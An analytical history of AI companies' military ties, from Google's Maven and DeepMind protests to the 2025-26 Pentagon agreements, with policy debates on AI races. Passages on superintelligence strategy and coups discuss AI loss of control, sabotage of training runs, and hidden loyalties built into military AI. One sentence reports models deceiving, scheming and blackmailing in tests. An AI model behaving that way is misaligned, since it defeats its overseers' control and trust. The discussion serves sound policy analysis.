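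Nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter that began to circulate inside the company on 16 May 2024. They stressed that they were not taking a position on any particular conflict, but argued that "any involvement with military and weapon manufacturing" went against DeepMind's mission and Google's AI Principles, and hurt the company's standing as a leader in responsible AI. Like the signatories of the Maven letter, they appealed to the company's stated values. The parts of the letter that TIME quotes do not discuss loss of control.

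The signers wanted DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were using Google Cloud, cut off any military user's access to DeepMind technology, and create a body to prevent such use in future. In June, Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, answered them at a staff meeting. She said DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers had to follow Google's terms of service.

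Her answer covered what DeepMind built but not everything customers might do with it. Google employees told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company had limited insight into how governments used its cloud and might be unable to tell whether a customer was breaking the terms. Google maintained that the Nimbus contract was not for highly sensitive or classified military work. Three months after the letter, Google had met none of its three demands.

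### The exclusions disappear

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list of applications it would not pursue. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reports that the list was still online on 30 January. Hassabis, who had negotiated DeepMind's 2014 sale, announced the change with James Manyika, a senior vice president, in Google's *Responsible AI*.

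Hassabis and Manyika gave two main reasons. The first was that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people used and many organisations built. The second was a global competition for leadership in AI. They thought democracies should win it, and that companies sharing democratic values should work with governments on AI that "supports national security". Google replaced the list with promises to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to check in each case whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

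Hassabis also said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) that Western democratic values were under threat and that capable AI models were now a commodity, available from Chinese, Western and open-source developers. He still thought nobody should have lethal autonomous weapons, but said "some countries are building them". He told Perrigo that Google's custom work would be in fields where it was the best in the world, such as cyber defence and protection against biological attacks, and that it arguably had a moral duty to help there.

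These are serious reasons for working with governments, but they do not explain why Google had to drop the list. The 2018 principles already allowed Google to defend military networks and did not prevent work against biological attacks. If models are a commodity, Google's refusal denies an army very little, but the army also has little need of Google. A better argument for dropping the weapons exclusion would have been that a democracy under attack needs weapons, as Ukraine did, and that a rule should not treat an air-defence missile like an invader's bomb. Hassabis came close to this argument when he spoke of threats to democracy, but all his examples were defensive work that did not involve weapons. That argument also would not justify dropping the surveillance exclusion, which had applied only to surveillance that violated international norms.

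Hassabis also insisted that "nothing's changed about our principles", arguing that Google had always weighed benefits against harms. Turner, who worked at DeepMind at the time, objected that Hassabis could not both remove the prohibitions and say that nothing had changed. The 2018 principles support Turner. They called for weighing benefits against harms, but their exception for large benefits applied only to technologies likely to cause overall harm. Weapons were prohibited under a separate entry with no such exception. After February 2025 Google could approve a weapon if it judged the benefits large enough.

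EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, criticised the change as a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). Five months later, Google accepted a prototype agreement with the Pentagon.

### Why staff pressure worked in 2018 and later failed

The share of employees who signed does not explain the difference. The Maven letter's nearly 5,000 signatures represented 5 or 6% of Alphabet's roughly 85,000 employees in the spring of 2018, about the same share as signed at DeepMind in 2024.

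Belfield attributed the success of 2018 to the scarcity of AI specialists, which made those who left hard to replace, and to their common culture, which had strong norms of responsibility. A small British survey he cites found that 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers in general. Hassabis said in 2019 that researchers should "vote with their feet", because they were in short supply. Belfield warned that these advantages might fade as universities trained more specialists and the newcomers had less in common.

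Laura Nolan told Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that layoffs had weakened staff across the industry and that companies hoped AI might replace engineers. She added that after Maven, Google had closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, which made it harder to organise. Employees also had more reason to be afraid, because in April 2024, a month before the DeepMind letter, Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against Nimbus. But lower demand for staff can't fully explain why employees had less influence, because top AI researchers were still in great demand in 2024 and DeepMind employed many of them.

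Publicity helped the Maven protest more than it helped later opposition. Workers leaked information about Maven to journalists and signed the letter after the first reports appeared. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* describes this as collaboration between workers and the media. Google depends on the goodwill of ordinary users, as Belfield pointed out, and the story stayed in the news while the company was deciding whether to renew the contract. The DeepMind letter became public only three months after it began to circulate. In February 2025 Google announced a change it had already made, so opponents had no pending decision to influence.

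Meeting the protesters' demands would also have meant giving up more business than before. In 2018 Google could satisfy most of them by letting one small contract lapse. By 2024 it was one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and the DeepMind signers were asking it to cut off every military customer. Amazon and Microsoft were already working with the Pentagon when Google withdrew in 2018, so competition is a weaker explanation than it seems. But by 2025 other AI developers, including OpenAI and Meta, had also opened their models to military work, so Google no longer stood out for doing so.

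The kind of work probably mattered most. Maven was a custom tool, and Google needed particular engineers to build it. Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that nine cloud engineers had refused to build a security feature that the company needed to win sensitive government contracts. By 2024 DeepMind's models were part of a general product that Google Cloud could sell to an army without any new work from DeepMind's researchers. A researcher who objected had no military task to refuse and could only stop improving the models altogether, which in practice meant resigning. More than 600 Google employees signed a letter against a classified Pentagon agreement in 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and Google signed the agreement anyway.

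## Safety researchers enter national-security policy, 2017 to 2026

While some Google employees were trying to stop their company from working with the Pentagon, other people worried about AI were looking for jobs there. They expected defence and intelligence agencies to strongly influence how governments handled advanced AI, and wanted people who understood the dangers to be working in them by then. This doesn't quite fit any of the four ways to work with the military, because a defence official helps to decide what the armed forces fund, buy and forbid but doesn't supply them with anything.

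### Careers in defence and intelligence

In 2013 a commenter on LessWrong argued that if safety-minded researchers pledged to resist secret government projects, the projects would hire people who cared less about safety. The career advice of the next few years rested on similar reasoning. An early example is *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, which Miles Brundage wrote in 2017 for 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good through their work. Brundage suggested that people interested in the long-term risks consider DARPA, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, and IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. For those who wanted to influence rules on autonomous weapons, he named both the office of the under secretary of defense for policy, which helps write the Pentagon's weapons policy, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants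 to outlaw some of the weapons.

Brundage also warned that newcomers could make an arms race more likely if they told officials that machine intelligence would bring an advantage over rivals but said too little about cooperation.

80,000 Hours made the case at greater length in *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised 2023). The charity expected the American military to get involved in developing advanced AI, because it had stayed ahead of its rivals for half a century through better technology and wanted to use AI to keep that lead. Few people in government understood AI. The charity thought that at least 20 senior offices would matter and that perhaps one entrant in ten would reach a senior post, so about 200 people should enter AI policy. Some might first take Pentagon jobs unrelated to AI to gain the experience they would need later.

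The charity expected the typical entrant to have little effect, and advised anyone offered a policy job at a leading AI company to seriously consider that first. Federal employees had told it that they more often stopped a harmful policy than brought about a very good one. Such successes are hard to see from outside, because policies that officials quietly stop go unreported. The plan also depends on people keeping their priorities through years of being promoted by superiors who don't share them. Someone who objected to every weapons programme would probably not rise far in the Pentagon, so the advice suited people who feared losing control of AI better than it suited pacifists.

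The advice continued through several changes of government. In *The US AI policy landscape*, from November 2025, 80,000 Hours still listed deciding how the military will use AI among the reasons to work in a federal department. It reported that departments spent about $11 billion on autonomous military applications in 2024, compared with $69 million for national AI research institutes. By 2026, some safety proposals gave the Pentagon a role in checking AI companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a suggestion that the Pentagon designate federally funded research centres to assess the standards for evaluating the most capable models.

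### The Georgetown centre

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run the Singularity Institute, investigated the grant. CSET's founding director was Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA. He had also worked in global health and, according to The Cipher Brief's *Jason Matheny*, at Oxford University. The foundation believed he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible at the lowest cost. His founding team included a former CIA analyst of Chinese science, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, and Helen Toner, who came from Open Philanthropy.

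Open Philanthropy explained its reasons in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It thought security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which "is not synonymous with security". The phrase came from a report by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy. A country can have the best technology and still suffer an accident with it, or frighten a rival into striking first. The foundation hoped officials with better advice would take those dangers seriously before they made large decisions about AI.

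The foundation also warned that it might be too early to give useful advice, and that CSET might prompt premature regulation by drawing attention to AI and security. It did not list the risk that officials would use CSET's research on Chinese technology but ignore its warnings about racing, although it had complained that officials had this bias.

Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left. He left for the White House in 2021, and that August the foundation recommended another $38.9 million. Together with an earlier $8 million grant, this brought its total support past $100 million, as CSET noted. A private foundation was paying for advice to the security agencies, whereas under a DARPA grant a defence agency pays outside researchers.

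CSET certainly placed people in government. Ben Buchanan, one of its founding fellows, also joined the White House in 2021, and discusses the Biden administration's AI policy in the interview *Ben Buchanan on AI*. CSET's analysts had studied the supply chain for advanced chips in detail, and in October 2022 the administration restricted exports of those chips to China. It is harder to tell whether the centre made officials more cautious about military AI. Matheny sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018. In its 2021 final report, the commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to adopt AI much faster. A commissioner who worried about accidents could get testing and human control into the report, which included both, but could not turn it into a case for restraint.

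### The UK institute's new name

Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gave chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the risks. The institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess the most capable models, and with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

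The institute's scope narrowed, although Kyle said its work "won't change" and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. In 2023, as eWeek pointed out, its stated goal was to "explore all the risks", starting with social harms. The government now said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Loss of control of AI remained a concern. Kyle (2025) told Parliament ten days later that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore this. For people mainly worried about loss of control, the new name had few drawbacks and brought more of the government into the work.

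Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at AI Now, was less comfortable with the defence partnership. AI Now is a research institute that Meredith Whittaker, one of the Maven protesters, helped found. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf (2025) took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of advanced AI. She argued that these models have security holes and that an adversary might extract sensitive data from them. She welcomed any effort to investigate this, but feared that superficial tests would clear the models before they were ready for defence work. She also wanted the testing kept separate from partnerships with industry. On the day it renamed the AI Safety Institute, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

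### Leopold Aschenbrenner and "The Project"

Career advice explained how to gain influence over security agencies. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on controlling future AI systems at OpenAI, supplied a theory of what the agencies should do with AI. His book-length *Situational Awareness* rests on five premises:

1. AI able to do the work of human researchers could arrive by about 2027, and superintelligence soon after.
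2. A lead of a year or two in superintelligence would let a country defeat any rival, even one with nuclear weapons.
3. China can compete, because it builds power stations much faster than the United States and can steal the algorithms from badly guarded American companies.
4. A treaty would not hold in a close race, because a country that broke it could pull decisively ahead within months.
5. Only a government can protect the work from spies and put it under a legitimate chain of command.

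He concluded that a coalition of democracies must get well ahead and stay there, and that American AI companies "have a duty to work with the intelligence community and the military". He argued that a two-year lead, unlike a two-month one, would let the coalition delay for six months if its safety tests looked bad, or offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in return for limits on dangerous AI.

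His evidence for the second premise was the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead beat the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people, and an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. But the coalition already had its better tanks and aircraft in the desert, while a country that had only just invented better weapons would still have to build them.

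In *IV. The Project* Aschenbrenner predicted that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028, perhaps as a joint venture like the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing. He did not trust company chiefs with a power he compared to the nuclear button, and said the special governance arrangements of AI companies had "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably meant OpenAI's board, which dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

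Aschenbrenner described the project as more a forecast than a recommendation, and critics judged it as a forecast. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts his premises about the speed and military importance of AI but denies that a government takeover follows. Lawfare, a website on national-security law, mentioned that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, later found him more reliable on computing and energy than on politics, since he had expected the government to tighten security and it had instead loosened chip export controls. Safety researchers also planned for a takeover. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) sets out seven features meant to reduce the risks if the American government did take control.

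### Dario Amodei's "entente"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reached a similar conclusion in October 2024, but his proposal did not include a government takeover. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about what AI could do for medicine and prosperity, but its section on peace and government starts from the premise that nothing about AI naturally favours democracy. Autocracies could use it to watch their citizens and conquer their neighbours, and whoever led might keep the lead, because AI would help to build better AI. Amodei concluded that democracies should form an "entente" to secure their supply of chips, deny chips to their adversaries, and use AI to become militarily superior. They would then share AI's benefits with any country that joined them, until their rivals were better off joining than competing.

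Amodei returned to the subject on 26 January 2026 (date from Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026) in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that he supported arming democracies against autocracies because "I simply don't think there is any other way." He feared that powerful AI might undermine nuclear deterrence by finding submarines or blinding the satellites that warn of a launch. He also argued that only a country with comparable AI could build countermeasures.

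This time he wrote much more about the danger from democracies. He proposed using AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He called domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "bright red lines", but did not think existing law would be enough to enforce them. He thought the government could probably record every conversation on every street corner without violating the constitution, and AI could turn the recordings into a list of citizens' loyalties. He did not rule out fully autonomous weapons or AI that advises on strategy, because both have legitimate uses in defending a democracy, but he asked for great caution and perhaps oversight by branches other than the executive. Within weeks Anthropic was in open dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

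Amodei's formula protects citizens of democracies more than it protects other people. He wanted intelligence services to weaken autocracies from the inside, and his red line on surveillance covers only domestic surveillance, so it doesn't protect foreigners whose messages an American system reads. The formula also doesn't specify who decides when a democracy has become too much like its adversaries. Critics whom The Decoder reported on doubted his position, pointing to Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, which helps the American immigration authorities track migrants.

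### Whether anyone could win the race

Max Tegmark, who had helped lead the campaign against autonomous weapons, answered the entente proposal in the month it appeared with *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He argued that the strategy was against American security interests whatever one thought of China, because if nobody knows how to control an AI smarter than people, the first country to build one loses everything along with its rivals. In an ordinary arms race, by contrast, the winner ends up better off than the loser. In the terms of the 2013 race model, he believed safety would be close to zero whoever won, so it hardly mattered how much the teams disliked each other. He expected a government that understood this to stop its own companies from building such an AI out of self-interest, while still letting them build powerful AI tools that people could control.

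Yudkowsky came to a similar view, although in 2002 he had dismissed attempts to slow AI research because he thought the most careful developers would stop first. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, called for an international halt. They argue that developers cannot choose the goals that AI systems acquire in training, and would get no second attempt with a superintelligence. They conclude that a superintelligence built this way would kill everyone, including the people of the country that built it. The book proposes that states gather advanced chips in places that inspectors can monitor, ban research into more powerful methods, and be willing as a last resort to bomb a data centre operating in breach of the rules.

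The two sides disagree about whether the country that builds superintelligence first will be able to control it. Aschenbrenner thought a healthy lead would give that country enough time to make sure it could. Amodei thought loss of control was a real risk, but denied that it was inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles". He accused the pessimists of treating a vague argument about incentives as a proof. That is a fair complaint about their certainty, but the lack of a proof that control will fail is not enough for a government deciding whether to race. It also needs some positive reason to expect control, and Amodei himself reported that AI models had deceived, schemed and blackmailed in tests.

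A national lead may also give less time than it seems to. If American companies are two years ahead of China but two months ahead of each other, none of them can safely pause for six months. This was one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting a single project. Amodei's plan for a coalition of countries does not solve this problem.

Much of the disagreement about treaties also depends on whether a government could control a superintelligence. Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty "fanciful" because any government that took AI seriously would be tempted to break the treaty and win. If Tegmark and Yudkowsky are right, a government that understood AI would feel no such temptation, because breaking the treaty would be suicide. The best remaining objection is that a government might mistakenly believe it could control a superintelligence, and would then have every reason to cheat. This is why Yudkowsky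 and Soares want the treaty backed by force.

Tegmark later wrote that people who considered themselves part of the AI safety community had increasingly split into two camps. He described the first as arguing that superintelligence is inevitable, so their own company or country had better build it. By that description, fear of AI led many people to work with the Pentagon and others to oppose the race to superintelligence altogether.

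### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, fits neither camp well. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which prepared training data for AI companies and the Pentagon. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agreed with the pessimists about control, writing that if people let AI systems conduct AI research at full speed without human involvement, "losing control is highly likely and the default". But they rejected a voluntary halt because armies want the abilities that would trigger one, such as hacking, and because nobody could verify that the other side had stopped.

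Hendrycks and colleagues based their alternative on two premises. The first is that a country close to superintelligence threatens its rivals, because it could either lose control and endanger everyone or keep control and dominate them. The second is that wrecking an AI project is much easier than protecting one. A rival could bribe an employee, subtly corrupt a training run to produce a poor model, attack the cooling system, or ultimately fire missiles at the data centre. Burying the computers would take three to five times as long as building above ground and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in. They concluded that no state could expect to finish a bid for dominance before another state sabotaged it. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described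 relations between the United States and China.

To keep deterrence between rival states stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that each side make clear in advance what it would attack and how. It also recommends that countries build large data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them, so that rivals do not attack sites that only run chatbots. It opposes an American Manhattan Project for AI of the kind Aschenbrenner expected, arguing that China would see the compound from space and would not wait for the project to succeed.

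The scheme depends on states being able to tell ordinary AI work from a bid for dominance, which is getting harder. Axios reported in January 2026 that AI did 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI. Amodei thought that one generation of AI might build the next without human help within a year or two. A Chinese general watching an American company would struggle to tell when it moved from assisted to fully automated research, and an attack a month late would be useless. Hendrycks and colleagues might answer that spying, unlike treaty inspection, needs no permission. But better spying would also make a treaty easier to verify, which weakens their case against one. They wrote that states will break treaties "without the threat of force", but Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a treaty backed by force. The two proposals differ mainly over whether states should agree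 on limits first or rely on threatening each other.

Beyond deterrence, the strategy was friendlier to the Pentagon. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted states to secure their own supply of drones and to use AI in military command and hacking. They argued that a country can fall behind even with the better invention, as Britain did when it introduced the tank and Germany later made better use of it. Because they worried that a human supervisor might end up clicking "accept, accept, accept", they proposed requiring explicit human approval for severe or escalatory attacks. They accepted that machines might handle smaller engagements alone, which the campaigners of 2015 had wanted to rule out.

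### Obedient armies and coups

These plans all concern one country's power over another, but *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025, considers a leader's power over his own country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, commanders of an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, and do whatever their leader tells them, he no longer needs anyone's consent. An elected president could then seize power almost as easily as a general. Davidson and colleagues also worry that a developer or an insider might build hidden loyalties into an AI system that an army later buys.

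Aschenbrenner had made half of this argument when he warned that a dictator with perfectly obedient robot soldiers would never again have to fear a coup or an uprising. Yet he named generals who refuse illegal orders as one of the safeguards that let Americans trust their own government with superintelligence. That safeguard also depends on the people below the generals, and replacing them with obedient robots would weaken it in a democracy too. Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, wants the United States to automate its military to stay ahead of China, but warns that if it does so without new checks, "we may never be free again". Amodei likewise worries about too few "fingers on the button", because a handful of people might run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

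Davidson and colleagues propose that armed forces build AI systems that obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, that no small group be able to direct these systems alone, and that independent experts check them for hidden loyalties. They do not ask democracies to stay out of military AI, and the argument does not show that democracies should. A commander may object that a weapon that judges whether its orders are legal could refuse a lawful one during a battle. That risk is real but fairly easy to limit, because the most important refusals here concern attacks on the country's own citizens and institutions, which a commander at war abroad has little reason to order.

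In 2002 Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could explain to a general why a machine should be free to refuse. The Forethought paper gives a reason that an officer sworn to defend a constitution might accept, and the reason also applies to systems far simpler than the minds Yudkowsky imagined. The paper doesn't settle who should write the rules for when a system refuses. If the government writes them, the people best placed to attempt a coup can remove them. If a company writes them, the country depends on an unelected supplier, and Amodei listed AI companies among those who might misuse AI to seize power.

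## OpenAI's policy change and the Pentagon contracts of 2025

OpenAI dropped its ban on military work in January 2024, about a year before Google removed its list of forbidden applications. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others had founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, partly because they worried about who would build advanced AI first and how carefully. By June 2025 the company had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

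### The wording before and after 10 January 2024

The old policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new policy prohibited using the service "to harm yourself or others", gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, and no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI made the change during a general rewrite of the page and did not announce it. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* drew attention to it the same week.

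Three possible military uses show how much the change mattered:

| Military use | Did the old policy allow it? | Did the new policy allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| A logistics tool that schedules deliveries of spare parts | No, on a plain reading | Yes |
| Intelligence analysis, such as summarising reports on a foreign navy | No | Yes, except for surveillance of communications |
| Target selection, such as ranking buildings for an air strike | No | Probably not, but the wording did not mention targeting |

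The old policy was not entirely clear about logistics, because it treated "military and warfare" as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm, and a lawyer might have argued that ordering spare parts carries no such risk. Under the new policy, an analyst could ask the model to summarise foreign newspapers but presumably not to search intercepted phone calls, because a spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* listed "communications surveillance" among the forbidden uses.

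Target selection is the hardest of the three to judge. Software that ranks buildings for an air strike plainly helps someone harm others, but it doesn't develop or fire a weapon. Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, told The Intercept that the company barred all customers, including the military, from using its technology to develop or use weapons, injure others or destroy property. He declined to say whether the ban on harm covered every military use.

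Felix said the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply, now that ordinary people around the world were using its tools. OpenAI also told Engadget that it was already working with DARPA on securing open-source software that critical infrastructure relies on, and that the old policy had left it unclear whether such work was allowed. This was a good reason to change the wording, since few people would object to protecting a power station from hackers. But OpenAI removed the whole category, when an exception for defensive security work would have been enough.

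Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, thought the new policy put "flexibility and compliance with the law" ahead of safety. She pointed out that developing weapons and fighting wars are often lawful, and that language models make errors that could kill civilians. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied AI since the 1970s, noticed that a ban on weapons alone might let OpenAI supply the systems around them. She thought it would be "disingenuous" to support a fighting force's command systems while claiming to have nothing to do with its weapons.

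The old ban may have restrained the Pentagon less than its wording suggests. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its models. According to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, citing Wired, the Pentagon was experimenting with a Microsoft version of the models as early as 2023. That year, OpenAI also refused to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban.

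### National security becomes part of the mission

OpenAI's models soon reached secret networks through other companies. Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024) reported that in August 2024 Microsoft and Palantir began to offer American defence and intelligence agencies AI services for classified work, in a partnership centred on OpenAI's GPT-4.

On 24 October, the day the White House published a memorandum on AI and national security, OpenAI (2024) argued that democracies should keep the lead in AI and that, with safeguards, the technology could help them "protect people, deter adversaries, and even prevent future conflict". Amodei had proposed his "entente" of democracies earlier that month. OpenAI said two of its teams would check each proposed national-security use against its policies and four values: democratic values, safety, responsibility and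 accountability. Its examples of suitable work were logistics, translation, summarising documents, scientific research and studying how to reduce civilian harm.

OpenAI still prohibited anyone from using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. This was hard to reconcile with deterring adversaries, since armed forces deter an attack mainly by being able to harm the attacker. A translation tool contributes to that ability only indirectly, and OpenAI could have limited itself to such tools, but less than six weeks later it announced a partnership with an arms maker.

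### Anduril and defence against drones

The arms maker was Anduril, which later led one of the teams building the US Army's new command system. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024), the companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations, and to combine the models with Anduril's hardware and software. The resulting systems would "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real time".

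OpenAI employees objected on internal forums the day the companies announced the deal. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*, which summarises reporting by the Washington Post, says some asked how OpenAI would stop anyone from using the technology against crewed aircraft. One employee accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons manufacturer, and another worried about OpenAI's reputation. Other employees supported the partnership.

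The question about crewed aircraft was reasonable. The companies' announcement, reprinted in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), said the partnership would focus on drones, but it described the threat as coming from both unmanned systems and "legacy manned platforms". Software that learns to track drones may also help to track a helicopter. Anduril was also developing autonomous drones that can carry out lethal attacks.

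Executives replied that the partnership covered only defensive systems. They also made a version of the race argument, saying that elected governments needed advanced technology because authoritarian states would pursue military AI regardless. Some employees answered that the United States also arms authoritarian allies. A promise to help democracies defend themselves therefore does not prevent their equipment from going to authoritarian governments.

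Even a defensive system was hard to fit into OpenAI's policy, because shooting down a drone destroys property. OpenAI could say that its model only identified the drone and that Anduril's equipment destroyed it, but Suchman had rejected this separation between a weapon and its supporting systems. A better argument is that a drone flying at a barracks may kill people, while destroying it need not hurt anyone. The signers of the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons had asked to ban only offensive ones, so many of them could have accepted such a system. If OpenAI agreed with them, it had reason to write an exception into its policy.

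Training a model on Anduril's data was custom work that OpenAI's engineers could refuse to do, as Google's engineers had in 2018. The Decoder describes criticism on internal forums but no organised refusal.

### The four prototype agreements

The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists a prototype agreement with OpenAI worth $200 million. It was OpenAI's first direct agreement of this kind with the Pentagon, whose Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) managed it. On 14 July, CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. This announcement probably included OpenAI's existing award rather than a second one.

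The CDAO wanted the companies to develop "agentic" workflows, in which an AI system carries out a series of steps towards a goal instead of answering one question at a time. An agent might collect maintenance reports, find the missing parts and draft an order for them. The same office was already giving military staff access to general-purpose models and had built models into Maven, which Google had once helped to develop. The four companies were therefore both selling the armed forces a general product and helping to build new tools for them under contract.

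OpenAI and the Pentagon described their agreement differently. OpenAI (2025) wrote about administration, including better access to health care for service members, easier use of purchasing data, and cyber defence. The Pentagon's notice mentioned "both warfighting and enterprise domains". In *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025), an OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that the company's usage policies still prohibited developing or using weapons. Both descriptions could be accurate, because "warfighting" can include planning and supply, but OpenAI's description alone would not have led readers to expect that term.

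Hassabis and Musk had both signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, but the pledge did not rule out the agreements Google and xAI now had.

The Pentagon initially committed only $1,999,998 to OpenAI, about 1% of the ceiling. OpenAI claimed annual recurring revenue of $10 billion at the time, so this was less than two hours' revenue. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a procurement record last modified in March 2026, still shows about $2 million committed in total, although the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year to June 2027. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* gives the same initial value for Anthropic's agreement. These records may not include everything the Pentagon later spent on the companies' models, but they make it unlikely that immediate income was the main attraction, any more than it had been for Google with Maven.

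The Pentagon used "other transaction agreements", which do not rely on standard federal contract terms, as GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) explains. Officials and companies can instead work out terms to suit a project. This flexibility is useful for a new technology, but it also means that outsiders need to see the agreements to know what a company has accepted.

Khlaaf, who had since moved to the AI Now Institute, criticised the speed of the projects in its *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks*, saying that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the agreements allowed. She also pointed out that the Pentagon had recently halved the office that oversees operational testing, and thought the four companies' models would probably fall short of the usual standards for critical military systems. A short project can be reasonable for a prototype, which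 is built to be tested, but the Pentagon moved OpenAI's work to classified networks in February 2026, only eight months after the first award.

### What the contract documents show

In September 2026, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages of contract documents. The outlet had obtained them through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The documents include the four original agreements and later amendments, but the government had blacked out many passages.

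The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended applications ranged from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting". All four agreements also referred to refining the companies' models for areas "such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". These purposes are much broader than the administrative work described in OpenAI's announcement.

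Each agreement also provided for the Pentagon and the company to share information. The Pentagon could give the companies test data for military tasks, briefings on operations and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would comment on those plans, report how well their models performed and forecast how the technology would develop. Google would also brief officials on how adversaries used AI. Some of these exchanges would be classified.

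Engineers and policy specialists from all four companies were to run tabletop exercises with the Pentagon, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026, which covered classified networks, went further and provided for its engineers to work inside the military in "warfighting support settings". These included combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations in a region or field. Unlike the DeepMind staff who objected in 2024, some engineers at these companies now have military work they can refuse, although their employers can look for volunteers.

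The papers therefore show that the companies agreed to work closely with the Pentagon on military tools, not just to sell it subscriptions. They do not show how many of the planned briefings and exercises took place. The passages that The Intercept quotes do not describe a tool for choosing targets, but the government withheld the descriptions of several products added in later versions, and these may include such a tool.

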